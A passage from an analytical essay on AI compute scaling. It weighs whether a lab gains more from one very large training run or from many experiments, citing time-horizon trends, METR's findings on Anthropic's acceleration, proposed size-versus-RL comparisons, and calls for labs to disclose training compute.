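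They checked one part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but share the same methods. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families. The line flattened somewhat at the top, but part of the flattening disappeared when they adjusted for the largest models being trained on too little text for their size. This is limited evidence, since it covers only two families, and their models were far smaller than the one in the example run.

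OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly after about 2028. In a forecast based on this projection, models would first complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the earlier trend continued. At 80% reliability, the forecast delay is seven years.

Their figures give a second estimate of what the example run is worth. They note that OpenAI's compute and the time horizon have grown at nearly the same rate, and the horizon doubled every seven months. Combined with their figure of a 3.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency, this implies that training with ten times the compute and the same methods makes the horizon about three times longer. At the trend rate, the horizon takes 11 months to grow that much, so the run would give an 11-month lead, the same as the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-4.5 suggested. METR has since found that Anthropic is improving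 about twice as fast as before, and at that pace the lead would last less than six months.

The lab would lose roughly 56 days of improvements by giving up most of its experiments, which offsets part of this gain. The larger run would still produce more progress overall, but by a much smaller margin at the newer pace, and this comparison leaves out its financial cost.

The model's weakest assumption is that only compute limits the search for better methods. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out an explosion of progress driven by AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips. If labour matters too, the link between compute and progress holds only when compute and labour slow down together, and AI agents could keep labour growing.

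Anthropic's recent record is hard to explain by compute growth alone. The company's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023. For compute alone to double the company's pace of progress, that growth would have had to jump to about sixteenfold a year, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

Tadepalli takes a middle position. He argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has good reason to buy more research compute, because ideas are of little use until someone tests them. He estimates that accounting for this extra compute lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. On this view, compute remains essential because it lets a lab run many experiments, which is no particular reason to put most of the chips into a single hundred-day run.

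### Comparisons that would decide it

The example lab can test the choice between size and RL on models it already has. It would start with two models, one pretrained with 10^25 FLOP and the other with 10^26, then give the smaller one 10^26 FLOP of RL and the larger one 10^25. Each would then have used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total. The new training would take about 11 days on the 116,000 GPUs from the lab's last run, or somewhat longer if RL used the chips less efficiently. If the larger model were clearly better, even after adjusting for serving costs, that would be a good reason to scale up. Repeating the test at the next scale up would show whether the advantage grows.

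The lab should also train two small models of equal size, one on the 10^26 model's output and one on the 10^27 model's. If the second is hardly better, the example run's model would probably have little value for training smaller models.

The most useful number for outsiders is the training compute of each released model. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies already have this figure and could publish it immediately. McCandlish concedes that publishing would put a company at a competitive disadvantage but thinks the matter has become too important to keep secret. So far, Anthropic has given only an upper bound for most of its 2026 models. With exact figures, anyone could compare models from the same lab that were trained a few months apart with different amounts of compute, and estimate how much of the improvement came from the additional compute.

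Anthropic's next pretraining run may be the best natural test. If Nesov's guess of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP is right, the run will be more than 15 times as large as those behind most of the company's 2026 models. Anthropic could publish the run's compute and loss and the model's score on the capability index, along with the scores of a smaller model given the same RL.
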